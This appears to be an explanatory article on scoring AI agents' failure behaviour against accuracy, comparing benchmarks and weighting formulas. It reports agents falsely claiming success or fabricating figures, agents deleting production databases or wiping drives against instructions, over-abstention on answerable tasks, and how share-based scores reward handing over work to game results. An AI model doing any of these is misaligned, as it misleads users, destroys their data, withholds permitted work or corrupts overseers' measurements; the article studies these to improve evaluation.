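# How much should failure behaviour count against accuracy when AI agents are scored?

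## What does it mean to score how an agent fails?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run code, query a database, click through a website or call a payment system, and it combines these steps to work towards a goal that a person has set. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a starting situation, an instruction and a check on the result. For example, in the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, a program compares the company database at the end of the run with the state a correct solution would have produced, and scores a match as 1 and anything else as 0. An agent's accuracy is the share of all tasks on which its final decision or result is correct. Some papers call this "task accuracy" or "decision accuracy".

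Accuracy does not measure failure behaviour, which is what an agent does on a task it doesn't complete correctly. For example, an agent that cannot find a customer's order may say so and pass the case to a clerk, or it may tell the customer that a refund is on its way. Both runs score 0 for accuracy. Some evaluators now count failure behaviour in the score as well. They may average it with accuracy to produce a compensatory score, in which a high value on one component can make up for a low value on the other. Or they may set a gate, which is a requirement that a run must meet to earn any credit, or that an agent must meet to pass, whatever its other scores.

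### How a run can end

The best outcome is a correct result, but an agent that doesn't complete the task can still fail gracefully by stopping safely and saying so, whether it abstains, asks, escalates or reports what is missing. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a demanding version called informed abstention, in which the agent holds back its next tool call, names the missing item, and then asks a question, runs one limited check, or hands over to a person. If a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus without saying which Sarah or how much, a good agent asks for exactly those details. If the manager answers and the agent then finishes the task, the run counts as correct, but in a benchmark where nobody is there to answer, the same question ends the run as a failure.

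A visible error is cruder than a graceful failure. The run crashes, uses up its allotted steps, or returns nothing, so the person can see that something went wrong but isn't told how far the agent got. Researchers do not always separate the two. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) use "honest failure" for both agents that report missing data and agents that produce no answer.

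In a silent failure, the agent returns a wrong or incomplete result as if it were correct. Kaynar and colleagues deliberately broke the tools their agents relied on. In one case, a truncated file read returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 across all rows, when the true figure was $48,750. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives an example from an airline desk, where the agent announces a $686 refund but the database has no record of one.

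Exact definitions of silent failure vary with the task. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of agents that build computer-aided design models, counts a failure as silent when the agent produces a valid solid that the software can display, explicitly claims to be done, and fails at least one check on the content. Agents working in a single attempt claimed to be done on 153 of 156 tries, and 22 of the tries were silent failures. Only 64.1% of the claims were true, so about 55 were false. The other 33 or so false claims presumably came with no valid solid, so a user who opened the file would have seen the problem. A false claim of success is therefore a silent failure only if the output also looks right.

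Harmful action, the last ending, does not fit neatly with the others because it can accompany any of them. The agent does damage beyond leaving the task undone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe how the software company Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during an explicit freeze on changes, and then plainly reported what it had done. The candid report did not undo the deletion. An agent can also do harm while reaching the right result.

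### Who notices, when, and what the person can still undo

Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy from 695 publicly documented incidents, and several of its categories concern what happens after an error. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. Deloitte, for example, gave a government department a report worth 440,000 Australian dollars that contained fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found them after publication. In 60 incidents, the failure was obvious but happened too fast to stop. A coding agent at PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. In 42 incidents, the damage could not be effectively repaired. Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's cache but wiped a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses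 the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. The categories overlap, and the counts include only publicly documented incidents, so they don't measure how often each kind of failure happens in use.

For a firm that lets an agent handle refunds, the endings might look like this:

| Ending | Who notices, and when | What the firm can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Nobody needs to | Nothing needs undoing |
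| Graceful failure | The clerk who receives the case, at once | Nothing needs undoing; the customer waits longer |
| Visible error | The clerk or the customer, usually soon | Probably everything, once someone has worked out which steps went through |
| Silent failure | The customer when no money arrives, an auditor months later, or nobody | A missing refund can still go out; an overpayment may be hard to recover |
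| Harmful action | Anyone, including people who never dealt with the agent | Sometimes nothing, as with a leaked card number |

Wang and colleagues argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the firm has deployed the agent, and above all on how much the agent completes between one point of human involvement and the next. A clerk can catch a wrong refund that waits overnight for approval, but the firm loses the money if the refund goes straight to the bank. Graceful failure also depends on the deployment, since handing over a case helps only if someone picks it up. A benchmark usually fixes these conditions in advance, so its score for failure behaviour describes the agent in one particular setting.

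### The same zero

The best-known criticism of scoring agents by accuracy comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They write that on web-agent benchmarks an agent scores zero if it abstains, and also scores zero if it exposes the user's card details on the internet during the task.

People who repeat this line tend to treat it as a finding. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, for example, present it as something that Kapoor and colleagues observed about current web-agent graders. But Kapoor and colleagues used the leak to illustrate how the scoring works, and they do not report that any agent leaked a card. When they searched the logs of their runs, they did find agents using the wrong credit card to book flights. That is enough to support their argument that two agents with identical accuracy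 can carry very different risks.

A single score of zero can hide large differences in how agents fail. Advani sorted 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs, all of which received a reward of 0, by the agent's closing message. In the retail tasks, 47% of the failures ended with a false claim of success and 28% with an admission or a hand-over, while the rest were unclear. In the telecom tasks, only 3% ended with a false claim and 79% were honest. The sorting used phrase matching, which is a blunt method, but human readers agreed with it on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

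The zero also hides differences between agents. In Kaynar and colleagues' broken-tool experiment, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar accuracy, with correct answers in 67.6% and 62.9% of runs. But DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 5.5% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 19.0%. The experiment deliberately injected faults, so neither agent would necessarily do as badly in ordinary work.

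### Partial progress, consistency and resistance to attack

Several other things that evaluators measure are easy to mistake for failure behaviour.

Partial progress is how far the agent got. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks and gives credit at about 27 checkpoints per task, because pass-or-fail marking gives the same zero to an agent that achieved nothing and to one that missed only a final verification step. The strongest agent it tested completed 20.6% of tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%; the developers of a newer agent report 30.6% and 66.8% in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026). Checkpoints do not answer the complaint about the credit card, though it sounds similar. If a refund takes six steps, one agent might complete five and leave a note about the sixth, while another completes the same five and tells the customer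 that everything is settled. Checkpoints on the state of the database would give both agents equal credit.

Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it runs the same task again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from the success rate *p*, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and 0 if the agent gets it right half the time. An agent that gives the same customer the same false assurance on every run therefore scores 1 for consistency on that task.

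The same paper measures robustness to faults as accuracy with failing tools divided by accuracy with working ones, capped at 1. Engineers call good performance on this kind of test "graceful degradation", which is easy to confuse with graceful failure. An agent that reports a broken tool and stops loses exactly as much on this ratio as one that makes up a number.

Resistance to attack is how well an agent holds up when somebody tries to make it misbehave, for instance by planting instructions on a web page that it will read. Rabanser and colleagues leave adversarial attacks out of their scope. The separation makes sense, because an agent could withstand every planted instruction and still tell customers about refunds that do not exist. In many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, the agent misread an ordinary request, with no adversary or unsafe instruction involved.

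### Two agents and a hundred refunds

Suppose a firm tries two agents on the same 100 refund requests. Agent N gets 90 right and 10 wrong without flagging them. Agent S gets 80 right, hands 18 to a clerk and explains why, and gets 2 wrong without flagging them.

| | Agent N | Agent S |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 80 |
| Graceful failures | 0 | 18 |
| Silent failures | 10 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
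| Graceful share of failures | 0% | 90% |
| Silent-failure-free rate | 90% | 98% |

Accuracy ranks N first. The last two rows show common measures of failure behaviour, which capture different things. The graceful share of failures is graceful failures divided by all failures, which is 18 out of 20 for S and 0 out of 10 for N. It ignores the tasks that succeeded, so an agent with 99 correct refunds and one silent mistake would also score 0%. The silent-failure-free rate is the share of all tasks, successes included, that do not end in a silent failure, so an agent that handed every request to the clerk would score 100%.

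That last possibility is the extreme form of over-abstention, which means stopping, asking or escalating on tasks that the agent could have done correctly. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, lists over-escalation and under-escalation as separate failures. Kapoor and colleagues found over-abstention on one of the benchmarks they ran, AssistantBench, whose instructions tell agents not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even when they had found the right information. When an agent should stop depends on how likely it is to be right. The confidence threshold is the probability of being right above which acting earns a higher expected score than failing gracefully.

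The table does not show how many of the 18 cases S could have handled correctly. If S could have handled 15, the clerk is mostly doing work that S should have done, but if it could have handled only 2, S is good at identifying the cases it can't handle.

All 100 of N's cases look finished, and nothing marks the 10 that are wrong, so the firm has to check cases that are mostly fine to find them. With S, 82 cases look finished and 80 of them are right, which is about 98% compared with N's 90%. The table counts each silent mistake equally, whether a refund is five dollars short or is paid into a stranger's account. N completes ten more refunds correctly than S and sends the clerk nothing, but it also makes eight more mistakes that nobody has flagged. Whether that is a good trade depends on information that isn't in the table.

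## How do existing benchmarks divide the credit?

A benchmark's designers decide how much a correct refund, a hand-over and an unflagged mistake are each worth, and therefore whether agent N or agent S does better on the hundred refunds. Many designers give every failure zero. Others deduct points for a wrong answer but not for an abstention, score failure behaviour separately and average it into an index, or publish a figure for it without counting it in the score.

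### Every failure scores zero

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a typical strict benchmark for agents. The agent types commands in a terminal to complete 66 tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and model training. Each task has its own tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models by running them on the same benchmarks, counts a task as passed only if all its tests pass within their time limit. It runs each task three times and reports the average pass rate.

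That rate was 59.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when Artificial Analysis added the benchmark to its index in September 2026. The other 40.9% of attempts scored zero, however the agent ended them. This rule has advantages, since a program can apply it without judging honesty and no agent can earn a good score by giving up. On the refunds, N scores 90 under this rule and S scores 80.

Some benchmarks let an agent abandon a task but give no evident credit for doing so. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, an agent can end a run by submitting its files or by calling a separate tool to abandon the task and give a brief reason, such as a missing required input. Artificial Analysis tells agents that they should not abandon a task merely because it is difficult and that it grades only submitted work. An agent that correctly recognises a task as impossible and abandons it therefore presumably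 earns no credit.

### A penalty for wrong answers

A simple way to reward abstention is to score a wrong answer lower than no answer. CRAG, which Yang, Sun and colleagues published in 2024, did this for systems that look up documents before answering. It gave 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test of models' knowledge and their ability to recognise the gaps in it. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The overall score, called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gets as many questions wrong as right, or if it declines them all.

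Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), justifies the penalty by arguing that a test which rewards correct answers without penalising incorrect ones gives models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question. It limits this argument to factual knowledge and acknowledges that attempts which might not work are useful in other contexts, such as coding a new feature. Agents do both kinds of work. A programmer can test a failed attempt at a feature and throw it away, whereas a made-up refund confirmation is much closer to a made-up fact. The case for a penalty of exactly −1 on factual errors therefore doesn't automatically apply to failed coding attempts.

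Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be right, because the same item gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to more than 100%.

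If *a* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up *h* × (1 − *a*) of all questions, and the index is

100 × [*a* − *h* × (1 − *a*)].

VentureBeat reported the figures for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. The middle rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54% | 43% |
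| Hallucination rate | 88% of the remaining 46% | 58% of the remaining 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40.5% | 33.1% |
| Neither correct nor wrong, mostly abstentions | 5.5% | 23.9% |
| Correct minus wrong | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Published index | 13 | 10 |

The small differences in the last two rows come from rounding. Gemini gave more wrong answers than Claude and abstained far less, but it came first because its 11-point lead in correct answers outweighed its 7 extra points of wrong answers.

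The +1, 0, −1 rule weights accuracy and the silent-failure-free rate equally if every wrong answer is a silent failure. The share of wrong answers is then 1 − *F*, where *F* is the silent-failure-free rate, so the score is *a* − (1 − *F*), or *a* + *F* − 1. This score ranks models in the same order as the plain average of *a* and *F*. On the refunds, N scores 90 − 10 = 80 and S scores 80 − 2 = 78, so N stays narrowly ahead.

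Models have improved a great deal on this test since its launch in November 2025, when all but three were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. In October 2026 the company replaced the questions with a set of 3,000, removing those that had become too easy, and renamed the index the Net Score. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a Net Score of 54, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a Net Score of 46. Fable's figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's Net Score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The penalty for wrong answers therefore turns Fable's lead of about nine points in accuracy into an eight-point lead for Carbon.

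All of this concerns question answering. Models take AA-Omniscience without tools and give one reply to each question, so abstaining has no side effects. An agent may discover that it can't finish a refund only after it has cancelled the order. Unlike declining to answer, stopping then would leave the order cancelled and the refund unfinished. The test also doesn't measure whether a model that admits to not knowing a fact would admit that a payment system had returned an error.

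### Two components in one index

Artificial Analysis ranks models overall by its Intelligence Index, a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate). The index doesn't include AA-Omniscience's Net Score.

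The non-hallucination rate is close to the graceful share of failures because both exclude successes. They differ slightly because a partial answer counts as neither correct nor hallucinated, so it improves the non-hallucination rate even if it includes no acknowledgement that something is missing.

Accuracy hasn't always counted for twice as much:

| Version | In use from | Accuracy | Non-hallucination |
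|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

The equal split in version 4.0 comes from VentureBeat. The company's version history gives no split for it, but the press figure fits that version's structure, since two parts of 6.25% make up half of what was then a 25% category. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model architectures with their scores, records the same 10% and 5% for version 5.0 that the methodology gives for 5.0.1.

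Version 4.1 ended the equal weighting. Artificial Analysis (2026) described that update as a shift towards agentic work, and it also removed one evaluation on which models had become too hard to tell apart. A shift towards agents could explain why AA-Omniscience's total weight fell slightly, from 12.5% to 12%, but not why non-hallucination lost more than a third of its weight while accuracy gained more than a quarter. In version 4.2 the total rose to 15% because Artificial Analysis (2026) wanted more weight on private questions, which companies can't train their models to pass. That reason applies equally to both components, and their ratio stayed at two to one. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain in either announcement why accuracy should count twice as much as non-hallucination.

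A ranking depends on more than the weights. The Omniscience Index put Gemini 3 Pro Preview ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 by 13 to 10, but the two components used in the Intelligence Index, accuracy and non-hallucination, reverse the order. Under the equal weights of version 4.0, Gemini scored 4.1 points (6.25 × 0.54 for accuracy plus 6.25 × 0.12 for non-hallucination) and Claude scored 5.3 (6.25 × 0.43 plus 6.25 × 0.42). With the later weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for non-hallucination, the same results would still have put Claude ahead, by 6.4 points to 6.0.

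The reversal happens because the two schemes use different denominators. The models' wrong-answer rates differ by only 7 points when measured over all questions, but by 30 points when measured over the questions each model failed to answer correctly. For this pair, the choice of denominator matters more than the change from equal weights to two-to-one weights. The same is true of the refund agents, where N led narrowly under the +1, 0, −1 rule, but S leads by 83 to 60 if accuracy counts for two thirds of the score and the graceful share of failures for one third.

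The index scores very little of how agents behave when they fail. Of the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, only AA-Omniscience has a separate component for failure behaviour, and it is a test without tools. The index does include several agent benchmarks, but their listed rules concern the quality of the work. One of them, AutomationBench-AA, gives an agent automating office software credit for each objective it completes, but zero for the whole task if it breaks a guardrail. A guardrail is a condition that was true at the start and must stay true. This rule penalises some harmful actions but gives an agent no credit for stopping and explaining why.

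### A separate figure beside the score

Other designers measure failure behaviour without deciding how much it should count against accuracy. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) does this with CACE-Bench, a benchmark for systems of agents that prepare lending decisions. Each case requires several kinds of evidence, and the system requests each kind from a chain of outside providers, any of which may fail to respond. If any source needed for the compliance decision hasn't responded, the system should escalate the case to a person. The silent-decision rate is the share of these cases that the system decides anyway.

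Unlike a silent-failure rate, this rate counts a loan approved without input from a required source even if the approval later turns out to be justified. The benchmark treats escalation as the right answer in these undecidable cases, which avoids the problem with S's 18 hand-overs, where nobody knew how many had been necessary. But the rate covers only undecidable cases, so, like the silent-failure-free rate, it can't reveal over-abstention.

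Akhtyamov reports the silent-decision rate in a table alongside false positives, missed flags and hallucinations, and doesn't combine them. The reference run covers 23,000 synthetic cases from seven Latin American jurisdictions, 3,582 of them undecidable. A system that didn't check whether its sources had responded made a decision in 55.1% of the undecidable cases. With a second layer, called the judge, which looks for errors and tries to repair them, that rate fell to 6.5%, missed flags fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and false positives fell from 22.5% to 5.0%.

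The judge, however, is a parametric simulation. Akhtyamov assumed that it detects each first-pass error with probability 0.85 and corrects a detected error with probability 0.92. It therefore removes 0.85 × 0.92, or about 78%, of errors. That leaves 22% of the original false-positive rate, or 4.9%, which is almost exactly the figure in the table. The same calculation would leave a silent-decision rate of about 12%, so some other part of the simulated recovery layer presumably accounts for the rest of the fall in that rate. No language model took part anywhere in the experiment, so even the 55.1% describes a simulated system and can't serve as an estimate for real agents. As Akhtyamov acknowledges, the run shows where the failure concentrates but can't establish how well any particular implementation would repair it.

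Reporting the figures separately lets readers decide how to weigh them. A bank could give priority to the silent-decision rate, while a firm with plenty of staff to check its agents' work might care more about accuracy. But the benchmark then has no single ranking, and anyone who wants one has to choose the weights.

### Half marks for progress

Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, use a formula with two equal halves that looks, at first sight, like an even division between accuracy and failure behaviour. *AgentWorld* is a framework for testing agents on simulated users with different personalities, and it awards partial credit as follows:

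credit = 0.5 × (steps completed ÷ total steps) + 0.5 × (correct state fields ÷ total state fields).

A state field is an item of stored data, such as an account balance. In Agarwal and colleagues' example, an agent fails after nine of ten steps with four of five state fields correct. Steps and fields each count for half the score, so it gets 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. Both halves measure how far the agent got, as the checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0* do, so what the agent reports about the wrong field doesn't affect its score.

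The formula can give the worse failure a higher score. Suppose another agent notices halfway through that the order number matches two customers, and stops to report it. It has completed five of ten steps and has two of five fields right, so it scores 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45. The agent that guessed which customer was meant and carried on may well get the 0.85.

Outside this formula, *AgentWorld* labels each failure by who was responsible and what went wrong. The labels include policy violations and missing confirmations, but not false claims of success. Teams can also write their own rules, for instance that the agent must confirm any transfer above $500. Agarwal and colleagues designed the labels to help developers find faults, and the labels don't change the partial credit.

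*Beyond pass@1*, a 2026 framework for long tasks, includes a Graceful Degradation Score. Despite its name, this score too gives credit only for the parts of a task that the agent completes, so an honest report of the unfinished parts does not raise the score.

### The rules side by side

None of the agent benchmarks in the table below gives failure behaviour exactly half of the score, though others might. The closest match is version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which weighted accuracy and non-hallucination equally, but these measured question answering and together made up one eighth of the total score.

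| Scheme | What it tests | Rule | Weight on failure behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | Customer-service agents | 1 if the final database is right, otherwise 0 | None |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agents working in a terminal | Pass only if every test passes | None |
| CRAG | Question answering with document search | 1 perfect, 0.5 acceptable, 0 missing, −1 incorrect | A wrong answer costs as much as a perfect one earns |
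| AA-Omniscience | Question answering without tools | +1 correct, 0 abstention, −1 wrong | A wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns |
| Intelligence Index 4.0 | Many abilities; failure behaviour only in question answering | Weighted average | 6.25% of the index, equal to accuracy on the same test |
| Intelligence Index 4.1 | As above | Weighted average | 4% of the index, against 8% for accuracy |
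| Intelligence Index 4.2 to 5.0.1 | As above | Weighted average | 5% of the index, against 10% for accuracy |
| AutomationBench-AA | Agents automating office software | Share of objectives completed; zero if a guardrail breaks | A gate against some harmful actions; no credit for stopping |
| CACE-Bench | Simulated lending decisions | Silent-decision rate reported beside other measures | No combined score |
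| *AgentWorld* partial credit | Agents using simulated apps | Half for steps completed, half for correct state fields | None; both halves reward progress |
| Graceful Degradation Score | Agents on long tasks | Credit for completed parts of the task | None; it rewards progress |

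## What does a given weight do to an overall score?

If a designer gives accuracy and failure behaviour half of the score each, agent N either narrowly beats agent S on the hundred refunds or loses badly, depending on how the designer measures failure behaviour. The results for N and S below are calculated from an invented example.

Let *w* be the weight on accuracy, a number between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − *w* for failure behaviour. Write *a* for accuracy, *F* for the silent-failure-free rate and *G* for the graceful share of failures. The designer can then choose between two formulas:

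- Rate version: *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *F*
- Share version: *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *G*

### Opposite winners at equal weights

| | Agent N | Agent S |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, *a* | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Silent-failure-free rate, *F* | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Graceful share of failures, *G* | 0 | 0.90 |
| Rate version, equal weights | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Share version, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.85 |

N wins the rate version by one point out of 100 and loses the share version by forty, although each agent's work is the same in both. The results differ because N's ten silent mistakes are 10% of its refunds but 100% of its failures.

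Rankings based on published results can flip in the same way. Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 64% for Grok 4, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. If every wrong answer counts as a silent failure and the weights are equal, Grok 4 scores higher on the rate version (0.50 to 0.47), while Claude 4.5 Haiku scores higher on the share version (0.45 to 0.38).

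The name of a measure doesn't always reveal its denominator. Jackson and colleagues' hallucination rate is 1 − *G* if there are no partial answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), which compares eleven models on multiple-choice questions, also reports a "hallucination rate", but divides wrong answers by all questions, which makes it 1 − *F*. It separately reports the share of wrong answers among those the model committed to. On the refunds, the three calculations give:

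| Silent mistakes divided by | Agent N | Agent S |
|---|---|---|
| All refunds | 10% | 2% |
| Refunds returned as finished | 10% | 2.4% |
| Refunds not completed correctly | 100% | 10% |

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) discuss the choice between the top two rows for classifiers that may reject an input when their confidence is low. The share of errors among accepted predictions helps somebody judge how far to trust a single accepted prediction, such as a doctor with a patient's result. For comparing whole systems, Traub and colleagues prefer the share of all inputs that end in an undetected error, because the other figure leaves out the rejected cases. The standard metric in their field averages the error rate among accepted predictions over every possible confidence cut-off. When they averaged undetected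 errors as a share of all inputs instead, the ranking of methods changed substantially on five of six data sets.

Their argument favours the rate version, but it doesn't settle how much weight *F* should have.

### The weight as a confidence threshold

In the rate version, a correct refund counts towards both *a* and *F*, so it gets *w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 point. A graceful failure counts only towards *F* and gets 1 − *w*. A silent failure counts towards neither and gets 0. The overall score is the average of these points, so at equal weights S gets (80 × 1 + 18 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) ÷ 100 = 0.89, as in the table.

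Suppose an agent has probability *p* of getting a particular refund right. If it acts, it earns 1 point for being right and nothing for being wrong, so its expected score is *p*. If it hands the case over, it earns 1 − *w* for certain. To maximise its expected score, it should act only when *p* is greater than 1 − *w*.

The weight on failure behaviour is therefore also the confidence threshold for acting. If a designer gives failure behaviour half the score, the agent should act whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the weight is 80%, it should hand over anything it is less than 80% sure of.

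Adding the same number to all three point values, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the rankings and the threshold unchanged. Doubling 1, 0.5 and 0 and then subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1, which is the rule AA-Omniscience uses. For any other weight above zero on accuracy, subtracting 1 − *w* and dividing by *w* gives

+1 for a correct result, 0 for a graceful failure, −(1 − *w*) ÷ *w* for a silent one.

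Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the threshold instead. They propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) for mistakes. This is the same penalty with *t* in place of 1 − *w*. They suggest thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The penalty of 2 is a slip, because the formula gives 3 for a threshold of 0.75 and 2 for a threshold of two thirds.

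Other published rules convert in the same way. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial systems that look up documents before answering, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer. Its threshold is 80%, equivalent to a weight of 20% on accuracy and 80% on failure behaviour. *I-CALM* (2026) includes a prompt offering a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Adding 1 to each score and halving the result gives 1, 0.7 and 0, so the threshold is 70%. If "I don't know" earned nothing, the threshold would be 50%.

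The most extreme option is to give failure behaviour all the weight. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for an answer that was correct or expressed uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule alone, a model could earn the full reward by abstaining every time. The training also penalised drifting from the original model's behaviour, which discourages this. One of the trained models, Qwen3-8B, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another.

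### What the threshold takes for granted

The calculation assumes that an agent has an accurate estimate of its chance of being right and has been told the scoring rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* did not tell the systems about its penalty, in order to measure how they behave as sold. A system that declines to answer only when its confidence is below 50% will lose points under an 80% threshold, even if its confidence estimates are perfect.

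This is why Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold. They argue that a single model could then be the best at every setting, because it can adjust. Without a stated threshold, no model will be best in general unless it is always right. An agent that estimates its own confidence well might behave more like N when told that the threshold is 20% and more like S when told that it is 80%. A benchmark that runs the agent once without stating a threshold measures both the agent's judgement and how closely its default caution matches the designer's weight.

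The calculation also assumes that an agent must either act or hand over, but an agent can often act and then check the result. Suppose it can try a refund, look in the database, and report the problem if the refund did not go through. If the check catches half of its failed attempts and the caught failures do no harm, acting at equal weights earns 1 point with probability *p* and an average of 0.25 points otherwise. Acting then scores higher on average than handing over immediately, which earns 0.5 points, if *p* exceeds one third. Agents that can check their work should therefore try more often under the same weights, if a failed attempt leaves nothing to clean up.

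The rate version gives a crash the same credit as a careful hand-over, since neither is a silent failure. A designer who wants to score them differently needs a fourth point value.

### Where N and S change places

In the rate version, N scores 0.90 at every weight, because it never fails gracefully and its *a* and *F* are equal. S scores 0.80 + 0.18 × (1 − *w*), so it overtakes N when 0.18 × (1 − *w*) is greater than 0.10. This happens when the weight on failure behaviour, 1 − *w*, is more than 5/9, or about 56%.

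The penalty gives the same answer. S completes ten fewer refunds correctly than N but makes eight fewer silent mistakes, so it scores higher if the penalty for each silent mistake is more than 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times the credit for a correct refund. In the share version, N scores 0.9 × *w* and S scores 0.9 − 0.1 × *w*, so S scores higher when *w* is below 0.9, which means failure behaviour weighs more than 10%.

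| Weight on failure behaviour | Penalty for a silent failure (rate version) | N, rate version | S, rate version | N, share version | S, share version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 33% | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 56% | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
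| 90% | 9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

If one agent completes more tasks correctly than another and also has fewer silent failures, it scores higher in the rate version whatever the weights are. The designer's choice of weights can change the ranking only when one agent is more accurate and the other has fewer silent failures, as with N and S.

The share version lacks this safeguard. Suppose one agent makes 95 correct refunds and 5 silent mistakes, and another makes 80 correct refunds, 10 hand-overs and 10 silent mistakes. The first agent makes more correct refunds and fewer silent mistakes, but at equal weights it scores 0.475 and the second scores 0.65.

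An agent that hands all 100 refunds to the clerk shows the same problem. Its accuracy is 0 and its failure behaviour is perfect, so it scores 1 − *w* in both versions. At equal weights that is 0.50, which is far below N's score in the rate version but above N's 0.45 in the share version, although N completed 90 refunds correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this problem in their index, where a model that abstained from every question would have placed fourth of 36. They add that this is rare in practice, since the most cautious model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions.

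Extremely cautious models do appear on leaderboards, however. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* has listed MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy there, at 67%, and an index score of 43, which implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong and had a non-hallucination rate of about 27%. In the share version at equal weights, Fable would score about 0.47 and MiniCPM5-1B at least 0.495, even with no correct answers. With two thirds of the weight on accuracy, Fable would stay ahead unless MiniCPM5-1B got more than about 31% of the questions right.

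### Points for handing over work the agent could do

The odd results in the share version all occur because an agent can raise its graceful share by failing more often. Suppose N hands over ten refunds that it would have got right and changes nothing else. It now has 80 correct refunds, 10 graceful failures and the same 10 silent mistakes. Its accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, but its graceful share rises from 0 to 0.50, so its equal-weight score rises from 0.45 to 0.65. The firm has gained nothing, and the clerk has ten more cases to handle. In the rate version, the same change lowers N's score from 0.90 to 0.85.

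To find out when such a hand-over raises the overall score, suppose an agent has *n* tasks and *f* failures, *h* of them graceful, so that *G* = *h* ÷ *f*. It now hands over one task it would have got right.

1. Its accuracy falls by 1 ÷ *n*.
2. Its graceful share changes from *h* ÷ *f* to (*h* + 1) ÷ (*f* + 1), a rise of (1 − *G*) ÷ (*f* + 1).
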